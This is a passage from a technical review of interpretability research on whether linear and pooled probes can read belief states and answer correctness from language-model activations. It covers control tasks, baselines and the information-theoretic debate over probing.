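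The researchers also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. This doesn't match an ideal observer who assumes that the source never changes and so averages all the numbers. After 300 numbers from the new source, that observer's estimate would be only (1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392. But the comparison doesn't settle how well the model updates, because the observer's assumption is false for this list, and an observer who allowed for switches would also give less weight to old numbers.

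The decoded quantity also may not be a belief about a hidden variable. The probes predicted the mean used to generate the numbers, which is also a property of the model's next-token distribution. As with Mess3, the probes could therefore succeed on a network that represented only its next prediction.

### Hidden Markov models in the prompt

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, came closer to the original belief-state experiments by giving pretrained models sequences from HMMs. A small transformer trained on a single HMM can learn its probabilities during training, but a pretrained model new to the process has to infer both the probabilities and the current hidden state from the prompt. The researchers tested 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 HMMs. As the prompts got longer, the models' predictions generally approached those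 of an observer who knows the process.

They examined the activations of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, in more detail. For an HMM with three hidden states, a linear probe using the 243 main directions of variation in the activations decoded the correct belief almost perfectly from nearly every layer. The decoded beliefs, plotted in a triangle, formed a noisy version of the fractal described earlier.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced its activation at one layer and position in one sequence with the activation from another sequence, then checked whether the prediction changed to suit the second sequence. They compared two processes with four hidden states. One changes state slowly and emits noisy symbols, so a good predictor has to combine evidence over a long stretch. For this process, the belief was already easy to decode in the first three layers, but replacing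 the whole activation shifted the prediction as expected only in later layers. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, which predicted the sequences less well, the probe also had a high R-squared, but the interventions failed entirely.

Dai and colleagues then tested which prediction method best explains the model's behaviour. They took an intermediate quantity from each of several candidate methods, edited the activations to match its value for a different sequence, and measured how far the output shifted accordingly. The most effective candidate was a weighted sum of the last few symbols, with weights learned from the prompt. On the slow, noisy process, it worked distinctly better than either a method that uses only the latest symbol or one that keeps a running estimate of the hidden state. They conclude that the models approximate the correct prediction from a limited window of recent symbols rather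 than carrying out optimal step-by-step inference. In a one-layer transformer that they trained on a single HMM, the output weights almost exactly matched the best weighted sum of the last eight symbols. This sum resembles the sum of one-symbol corrections that Piotrowski and colleagues found after the attention block.

This conclusion is compatible with the near-perfect decoding of the correct belief because old evidence loses its relevance. Information about the hidden state fades by about 10% per step in the slow process and by half in the faster one. A long enough window of recent symbols therefore nearly determines the belief, so a probe can recover the belief from the window. Distinguishing the two explanations would require sequences on which the window and the full history lead to clearly different beliefs.

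### A model trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant

The next study uses a task closer to what people ask of language models. A user has fixed preferences about the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of a flight, and an assistant has to infer them. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and learns which one the user prefers. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief about each preference after every round, and these beliefs determine the best recommendation.

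Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B on this task. One had no training on it. Another had learned to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes in early rounds, when it has little evidence. The third had learned from the flights users preferred. The researchers fitted linear probes to three parts of Bayes' rule: the belief before the last round (the prior), the belief after it (the posterior), and the change in belief that a round produces.

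| | Untrained on the task | Trained on users' true choices | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | near chance (0.33) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Probe error for the prior | little or no signal | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Probe error for the posterior | little or no signal | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with the change in belief | little or no signal | 0.53 | 0.59 |

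The probe error here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. All three quantities became decodable in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models. Comparison with the untrained version shows that fine-tuning caused this, so the results are evidence that training can produce such representations, but not that ordinary pretraining does.

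The beliefs of the model trained on the Bayesian assistant also influenced its recommendations to some extent. The researchers blended in activations typical of users with a strong preference, such as for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. This model's accuracy was 77%, with both kinds of case weighted equally. The model trained on true choices scored 52%, close to chance. The intervention had to cover eight layers and more than 30 token positions, because editing a single layer and position had no effect.

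Tsvilodub and colleagues also used the exact formula to compute recommendations from the beliefs the probe decoded. For the model trained on the Bayesian assistant, these recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, barely more than the 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the model trained on true choices, they agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own, so its activations contained useful information that its recommendations did not fully reflect.

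The researchers also restricted the model's attention to find out how it combines evidence. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when they allowed only the connections needed to gather evidence from all rounds at once, and to 56% when they allowed only those needed to pass an updated belief from each round to the next. Neither method fully explains the model's behaviour, but like Dai and colleagues' result, this one gives little support to step-by-step updating.

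### Searching for beliefs without labels

All of these studies chose the hidden variable in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for beliefs that Gemma-2-9B might have learned from ordinary text, without specifying what they would be about. Levinson took a dictionary of 16,384 directions from a sparse autoencoder, grouped those that lie close to a common low-dimensional space, and tested whether each group's activity on web text fits inside a triangle or a tetrahedron, as a belief over three or four states would. Thirteen groups passed this screening. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, the same method recovered all five, with an average R-squared of 0.61.

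A triangular shape alone is weak evidence of belief states, because it can be what Levinson calls a tiling artifact. Suppose one direction is active in questions, another in instructions and a third in narrative. Together they can cover different parts of a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture, such as a 60% chance that a passage will turn out to be narrative. In that case, the full position in the triangle predicts the next token no better than the best single direction does, whereas it should predict better if the model represents a mixture.

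Levinson therefore compared the two as predictors of the model's probabilities for 50 tokens. The full position did significantly better for five of the 13 groups, either near the corners of the shape or in its interior. None of the three control groups, made by combining directions at random, passed in the reported results, although a table caption mentions one that did. The test is fairly lenient, because the position combines information from up to 26 directions and only has to predict better than one of them. Levinson acknowledges that the group with the most consistent advantage might combine several overlapping distinctions rather than represent a single belief.

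In the second test, which was causal, Levinson steered the model towards each corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Only one group passed both tests. Its corners appear to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person writing, and its steering score was 0.419, compared with 0.358 for the best control group. Levinson did not run the causal test on the other four groups that passed the predictive test, because their corners lacked sufficiently reliable descriptions.

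The evidence is doubtful even for the successful group. The judge could not recognise the second-person corner in unsteered text. The group's predictive advantage also held only near the corners, where the model would be almost certain of one state. In the interior, where a belief would be a mixture of states, the best single direction predicted better for most tokens. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary, and they come from a single layer of one model.

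### Beliefs about stories

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, came closest to studying everyday use of language models, though their short stories were machine-written. They had Llama-3.1-8B read each story one sentence at a time and asked the model after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening it was on a scale from 0 to 10. A linear probe on activations from the story, before any question, predicted the model's ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering along the probe's direction at one layer had no lasting effect because later layers cancelled it, but steering across several layers changed the ratings.

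The probe's target is the model's own answer, so the probe can show that the activations predict what the model will say, but not that the rating is correct. A rating is also not a probability, so a 5 for sadness could mean either that the story is certainly a little sad or that the model's probability is split between very sad and cheerful. Bigelow and colleagues averaged the 11 possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, and this average doesn't distinguish the two cases.

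Other work on pretrained models has mixed results. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that the vectors that attention passes between positions are ordered by the model's uncertainty and move along this ordering as evidence accumulates. This suggests that the models track how uncertain they are, but a single scale of uncertainty does not specify which possibilities remain. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models asked to state their posteriors without a reasoning step did not update accurately, even where a simple formula gives the correct answer.

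Good evidence shows that language models represent some hidden quantities in a form that linear probes can read, at least when the researcher controls the source or trains the model on the task. No study here has shown that a pretrained model has a correct probability distribution over a hidden variable of ordinary text, because none had the correct distribution for comparison. Levinson proposes building datasets in which people can reliably label where a passage lies between several states. Jerpelea suggests estimating how a variable such as syntax changes over the course of a model's training text, then using that estimate to predict the geometry in the model before looking for it.

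## How is a probe built that predicts whether an answer is right?

A correctness probe has a usable target because people can often check whether an answer is right, whereas nobody can compute the correct belief about a hidden variable of ordinary text. Researchers still have to choose the exact label, which activations to read and how to fit the probe, and each choice changes what a high score means.

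### The label

The simplest label is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had each model answer every question once, compared the answers with the correct ones and left out refusals. Free-text answers are harder to grade because string matching would reject "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", so Sarfati and colleagues used a language model to grade them in the forecasting study described earlier. Any grading mistakes become errors in the labels. If the model samples its answers at random, a single label also depends on chance, so two questions that the model would each get right 60% of the time can end up with different labels.

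Repeated sampling removes most of this luck. For P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data. The loss on these 30 examples is

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability. It is smallest at p = 20/30, so the yes-or-no labels teach the model to predict the fraction of right answers. This fraction describes the question rather than any one answer, and it can be high without much knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

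P(IK), introduced in 2022, differs from later probes because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output. Their results therefore don't show what a linear probe could read from the original activations. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions. Trained only on trivia, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on filling in a missing word in a passage. Its predictions also depended on the prompt. The predicted probability of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

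A model could do well at this task by judging how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with 12 billion parameters and different training data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right (0.463 versus 0.408 for the first model, and 0.477 versus 0.409 for the second). P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are small, so much of the signal could be general difficulty.

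Both of these labels require knowing the correct answer to every training question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided this by training probes to predict semantic entropy, which they computed from ten sampled answers to each question. They divided the questions into high and low entropy, at the threshold that made the values within each group most alike, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from a single activation. The ten samples are needed only for training, and afterwards the probe adds almost no computation to the model's normal run. It predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task.

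A semantic entropy probe predicts whether the model's answers would vary. If the model repeats the same misconception every time, the probe should predict low entropy even though the answer is wrong. Kossen and colleagues still found that these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC on average for every model tested, by between 0.022 and 0.105. They suggest that entropy is easier to read from the model's activations because it is a property of the model itself, while a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics in its training data happen to be hard.

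A probe trained to predict semantic entropy can also rely on shortcuts. One of the datasets contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have only a few different meanings, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of question. Another experiment makes it less likely that shortcuts fully explain the probe's performance. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy also fell, although its training data had no such passages.

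High semantic entropy can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has many good answers. In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate these cases using labels from a larger model. These labels are available for every token of ordinary text, so they don't require questions or graded answers. Linear probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others.

A probe trained on correctness also needs enough wrong answers to learn from. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained linear probes on easy questions, of which the models got more than 90% right, and tested them on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 24.7% of these right, and its probe had a Brier score of 0.494, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Such failures may become more common, because questions that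 strong models get wrong are increasingly expensive to write. As a substitute for such questions, Hager and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by randomly setting some values in its attention layers to zero, trained the probe on the copy, and applied it to the intact model. The Brier score improved to 0.227. Always predicting 0.247 would have scored 0.186, but that requires knowing the model's accuracy on the new questions.

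### Before, during or after the answer

At the last token of the question, the model has not yet written anything, so the activation is the same whichever answer it later samples. A probe at this position can at best estimate how often the model gets the question right, and can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. However, the estimate is available early enough for the system to decline the question or look something up.

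Semantic entropy is also a property of the question, which may be why Kossen and colleagues lost only a little accuracy by reading the activation before the answer. The difference is larger for correctness. Hager and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear probe to activations from before and after the answer, using three test sets and three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Without the damaged copies, the probe after the answer had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a hard general test, the AUROC was 0.558 before the answer and 0.741 after it.

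Orgad and colleagues looked for the best position within the answer to probe. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether it is right. They define the "exact answer" as the tokens whose change would alter correctness. They fitted linear probes at many positions and used separate validation data to choose the layer for each. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less strongly, towards the end. The table gives some of their AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models. Its last row uses the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the exact answer, which requires no probe.

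| Signal | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token probability in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Probes at the exact answer could also distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so they detect more than the question's difficulty. But the method requires a language model to find the exact answer in the response first, and it is unclear what the exact answer would be in a long response that makes several claims. The probes also transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills.

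Later work also treats token position as important but chooses positions differently. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) selects tokens during training, picking those that look most like signs of error in both wrong and right responses, and trains the detector on them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses activations at the last token of the answer and the first token after it. As a control, it also uses the third token of the question, whose activation can't contain information about the answer. To separate information about this answer from information about the question, it tests whether the activation after the answer improves predictions based on the model's accuracy on that question over 20 samples.

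### Pooling over a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often write a long chain of thought before they answer, and no single token in it is an obvious place to read. Pooling combines the activations at many positions into one input for the probe. Sarfati and colleagues compared three methods. With x₁ to x_N for the activations at N positions in one layer, mean pooling takes the average:

mean = (1/N) Σ xᵢ.

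Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on a learned vector q:

attention = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ).

Covariance pooling averages products. It first computes two short lists of weighted sums from each activation, using learned matrices L and R, and then multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other:

covariance = (1/N) Σ (Lᵀxᵢ)(Rᵀxᵢ)ᵀ.

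With 64 numbers in each list, the result is a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages. In all three cases, the probe then takes a weighted sum of the pooled values and adds a constant.

Only mean pooling keeps the probe linear in every activation. The probe's score is then the average of the scores that one linear probe would give at each position. An attention probe also averages these scores, but the activations determine the weight of each. Suppose the scores at three positions are 0, 0 and 3. Mean pooling gives 1. If q·x is 0 at the first two positions and 4 at the third, the third gets a weight of about 0.96 and the attention probe gives 2.9. With only one position, the weight is always 1, so the attention probe becomes an ordinary linear probe. A covariance probe is quadratic even for one position, so its success is not evidence that correctness is linearly encoded. Doubling the activation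 quadruples the pooled values, and reversing its sign leaves them unchanged.

Simpler methods often predict correctness nearly as well as more complex ones. On GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, Sarfati and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.768 with mean pooling and 0.790 with their best covariance probe. On their 8-billion-parameter forecaster, probes at the end of the prompt reached about 0.76, and the covariance probe late in the reasoning reached 0.756. Probing the reasoning could add little here because a forecast depends heavily on the evidence in the prompt.

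For mathematics, the probe was linear and took as input only the single activation just before the final answer. It was trained on one set of problems and tested on competition problems. On Qwen3-8B it had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for log-probability confidence, the best measure that used no probe. So even after a chain of reasoning, a linear probe can predict correctness well from a single activation in the right place.

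Pooling over a trace is also risky because the model may draft its answer or state its confidence partway through, and the probe could then read that statement. Sarfati and colleagues cut off the text before the final answer, but many of GLM-4.7-Flash's traces still contained a draft. On all 2,960 test responses, the probe's AUROC was 0.099 higher than that of stated confidence. On the 423 responses with no such draft and a usable stated confidence, the advantage was 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero. In a similar check on the larger GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 responses remained and the probe had a clear advantage of 0.110.

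### Reading the final answer of DeepSeek-R1

The choice of pooling made a far bigger difference in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, would eventually choose on multiple-choice questions. An attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the text, while a linear probe on one activation at a time reached 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, about chance.

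Before the model writes down its final answer, the answer is probably readable at some tokens but not at others. The linear probe could use only the activation it was given, while the attention probe could give most of its weight to the few useful positions. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe would probably have concluded that the answer was not decodable until the model wrote it down. Since the attention probe's last step is also a weighted sum, the information at those positions may well be linearly encoded.

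The size of the gap is less certain because Boppana and colleagues tuned the training settings for the attention probe and reused them for the linear one. A linear probe with its own settings might do better. They also did not report results for a mean-pooled probe, which would show how much of the gain comes from combining positions and how much from choosing among them.

The probe in this experiment predicts the model's final choice, whether or not it is right. If DeepSeek-R1 settles early on a wrong option, a probe that predicts that option counts as accurate. High confidence from this probe means the model is unlikely to change its answer, so it can be used to cut off unnecessary reasoning. Stopping once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the original accuracy on these questions and used 68% fewer tokens. But a probe for the final choice can't replace one for correctness. The linear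 probe's failure here also doesn't contradict its success on mathematics, where it read activations at a fixed position and had a different target.

### Layer, loss and regularization

Information about correctness is usually easiest to read from the middle layers onward. Orgad and colleagues found the best results in middle to later layers, and Sarfati and colleagues in layers 19 to 24 of their 36-layer forecaster. Kossen and colleagues found that their semantic entropy probes generally improved towards the later layers for short answers, but more often did best in intermediate layers for full sentences. They think this is because the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a longer answer often has little to do with the answer's meaning.

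Some of these studies used their test data to choose a layer. Sarfati and colleagues compared 756 combinations of three kinds of pooling, 36 layers and seven stretches of text on the test questions. They used the results to choose their probe for the forecaster, so its scores may be slightly too high. For the GLM models, they used separate validation data to choose. Boppana and colleagues also reported the layer that did best on their test questions, but they did the same for the probe trained on random labels. That probe scored 28%, which suggests that searching for the best layer added very little to the scores.

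Most correctness probes are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p if the answer is right and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong, where p is the probe's output. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when p equals the true frequency of right answers, as in the P(IK) calculation above, so p can be read as a probability, at least on data like the training data.

Regularization limits how closely the probe can fit its training examples. When a linear probe has enough weights to fit its labels perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the predictions move towards 0 and 1 even if the pattern it has fitted is accidental. An L2 penalty prevents this by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Kossen and colleagues used one with standard settings. Other researchers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training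 step.

These settings can determine whether a probe appears to work. On DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 75% when Boppana and colleagues made the weight decay 100 times stronger. Accuracy fell to about 25%, no better than guessing among four options, with a learning rate 100 times smaller. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information unless the researcher has tried several settings.

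### A probe on the path through the layers

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) used the way the activation changes across all layers rather than choosing one layer. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they recorded each feed-forward block's update, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream. They added these updates up layer by layer and described the path of the running sum with eleven numbers per layer. One is the cosine between successive updates, which is near 1 when the path is smooth. Another is the length of the running sum divided by the total length of the updates so far, which is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 when the updates cancel. The eleven numbers overlap somewhat, since two are identical and "curvature" is one minus the cosine between successive updates.

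A logistic regression combined these features with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Its penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which makes it easier to see which features matter. Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five tasks. They measured the error rate among answers above a confidence cut-off, averaged over every possible cut-off. The probe improved on the model's own option probabilities in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The gain was largest where those probabilities ranked answers badly. For Llama-3.2-3B on a general knowledge test, the average error rate fell from 50.5% to 28.7%, while for Qwen2.5-14B it fell only from 11.1% to 10.9%.

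The path features also did at least as well as a nonlinear probe on the full activations in 24 of the 45 cases. But on a task about errors in summaries, the nonlinear probe was much better for some models. For Llama-3.1-8B, its average error rate was 13.0%, compared with 21.1% for the path features, which therefore leave out useful information.

The last step is a weighted sum, but cosines and lengths are nonlinear functions of the activations. The result therefore shows that the path contains information about errors, but not that a linear probe could read it from an activation. Despite the title, the output is also not a calibrated probability. Eusebi and colleagues weighted the training loss so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall. If 10% of answers are wrong, an answer with a 10% chance of error therefore gets a predicted chance of 50%. This doesn't affect their measure,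 which depends only on how the answers are ranked. They fitted a separate probe for each model and task, and in early tests on new tasks, the probes beat the option probabilities in only some cases.

### Which models the evidence covers

The P(IK) study used Anthropic's own models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The later studies used open-weight models because outside researchers need access to the activations. Orgad and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Kossen and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion. The largest model with a correctness probe in this group is GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion per token.

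Boppana and colleagues provide the evidence on larger models, but their attention probes predict only the model's final choice. Accuracy rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion and 88% on DeepSeek-R1. This is partly because larger models can answer more of these questions from memory, and so settle on an answer earlier. On harder science questions, the same probe reached only 68% on DeepSeek-R1, and one for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS reached 51%. None of these results shows how well a linear probe would predict correctness on the strongest current models, whose activations are not public.

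## How can a probe succeed when the network has not computed the uncertainty?

A correctness probe can reach an AUROC of 0.8 even if the network has not computed its own uncertainty. The probe may have memorised its labels, or it may be using a property of the input that predicts correctness, such as how hard the question is. It may also be decoding an answer that the model has already written. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the score alone, so they compare the probe with control baselines.

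### Probes that memorise

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing on held-out data. This fails when the held-out examples share parts with the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied the problem in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe predicts one of 45 grammatical tags from a word's activation in ELMo, a 2018 language model. The test sentences were new to the probe, but most of their words also occurred in the training sentences. A probe could therefore do well by identifying each word and outputting its usual tag.

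Hewitt and Liang measured this by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and using that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They call predicting these tags a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

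A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

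Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

Control tasks are harder to build for uncertainty. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Beliefs and correctness depend on the whole input, so researchers usually shuffle the labels among the inputs instead. Shai and colleagues did this for Mess3 to check whether the linear map had enough weights to fit arbitrary labels. Dai and colleagues fitted their probe to shuffled beliefs and scored it on unshuffled test data, where a high score would have indicated a fault in the procedure. Neither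 check can detect a probe that relies on a real but uninteresting property of the input, because shuffling also removes the link between that property and the labels.

A control can reverse the conclusion drawn from a probe's score. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained nonlinear probes to predict an object's typical colour from the activations of six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A prediction counted as correct if the right colour was among the probe's ten most probable tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B the probe scored 0.824, but a control probe, trained with the colours randomly reassigned among the objects, scored 0.882. The control probe beat the real one on all six models. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by listing the common ones for every object. When the task was to predict a word's first letter, the probe on one version of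 Gemma-2-9B scored 0.912 and its control only 0.346, so that probe had decoded information about individual words.

Nadaf concludes that none of the methods tried could recover the colours from the activations, but the scores support a weaker conclusion. If a probe that ignores the object already scores close to the maximum, one that does recover information from the activations can score only slightly higher. Accuracy has the same weakness as a measure of correctness probes. If a model is right 94% of the time, a probe that always predicts "right" is 94% accurate, although its AUROC is only 0.5.

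A shuffled-label control can also show that the assumed chance level is wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained linear probes on Ouro, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probes had to pick the best of several candidate answers, which a random choice would do 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, and Kirin could not find out why. A probe at an early layer on the first pass scored 40%, which is well above 28% but only 6 points above its shuffled control.

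### An objection from information theory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a network that encodes a property and a probe that learns to predict it. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe can miss some of this information, so each one gives a lower bound. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, researchers have no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

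Pimentel and colleagues also argue that, under this definition, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. Activations can't contain more information than the input, as Alain and Bengio had pointed out, and they contain no less, because two different sentences almost never produce identical activations. The same argument applies to belief states. The sequence of symbols determines the correct belief, so any network that gives different sequences different activations contains the belief in this sense, even if its weights are random. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information, though they do not define ease. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum is one rough way to define it.

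They also object to control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on its context, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is then a lookup table, and selectivity rewards probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising. Their alternative, the control function, keeps the labels but replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word. They measured how much information about the property this removed. For part-of-speech tags, the transformer BERT had a higher estimate of this information than ordinary word vectors in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's advantage was at most 12%. The estimates are rough, since some of the estimated advantages were negative and the true values can't be.

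Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction. They split the probe's average loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, I(T; R) is the information the activations contain about it, and KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. Since H(T) is fixed, a low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same error if the randomisation is good, and they report that the two agree closely in practice. Their numbers are less convincing, since the rank correlation between the two criteria over more than 10,000 probe settings was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language.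 They found a similar correlation when they measured a single criterion in two ways, but criteria that agree so weakly will often favour different probes.

Both sides accept that a probe's score means little without a baseline. For belief states, the natural baselines are a probe's scores on the activations of an untrained network and on the input symbols.

### Beliefs that an untrained network also contains

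*Markovian Circuit Tracing* makes both comparisons on a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and six symbols. The model has three versions with the same transition rules, which differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state. In the easy version, three of the four states emit a characteristic symbol with a probability of 0.72 to 0.78. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol with a probability above 0.25. The experiment used five two-layer transformers for each version, and the loss of all 15 was within about 0.02 nats per token of an exact Bayesian predictor's.

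Linear probes on the trained transformers decoded the correct beliefs with an R-squared of 0.925 in the easy version, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one. These scores are high, but without a baseline they don't show that the transformers had learned to track beliefs. The table compares the probe's error on the trained transformers with its error on two baselines: transformers of the same design with random weights, and a record of the last four symbols. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the correct belief, so lower is better.

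| Version | R-squared, trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and decoding the belief from the last four symbols worked as well as decoding it from the trained transformers' activations, or better. In the hard version, the error from the symbols was about a seventh of the error from the trained transformers. All the errors in that version are small because weak evidence keeps the correct belief close to its average.

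An untrained transformer can do this well because it still passes the symbols along. Each symbol has its own random embedding, and attention with random weights mixes in the earlier ones, so a weighted sum of the activations can recover much of the recent history. That history is nearly enough to determine the belief state in this process, because the transition probabilities imply that information about the hidden state fades by at least a third with each step, leaving less than a fifth after four steps. The trained transformers may well compute beliefs, since they predict almost perfectly, but the probe's success isn't evidence that they do, because it would have succeeded even if they didn't.

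A second test in the same work estimated the hidden state's transition probabilities from the activations. It sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often one cluster followed another on new sequences. In the easy version, the estimates were about as accurate for untrained transformers as for trained ones, with errors of 0.120 and 0.114. In the hard version, neither did better than random labels. Training clearly helped only in the medium version, where it lowered the error from 0.271 to 0.221, with an improvement for all five transformers. The last four symbols had been the best basis for decoding beliefs, but here they did far worse than random labels, with errors of 0.78 to 1.03. The untrained and four-symbol comparisons for this test were added after the first results, but a repetition with different transition rules confirmed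 that the method works less well as the symbols become less informative.

If a probe does no better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the trained network may still use the information. In the easy version, replacing an activation with the average activation for a chosen hidden state cut the divergence between the output and that state's symbol probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. The clusters therefore affected the trained transformers' predictions, even though they described the process no better than clusters from random weights. In the hard version, the right and wrong averages had practically the same effect.

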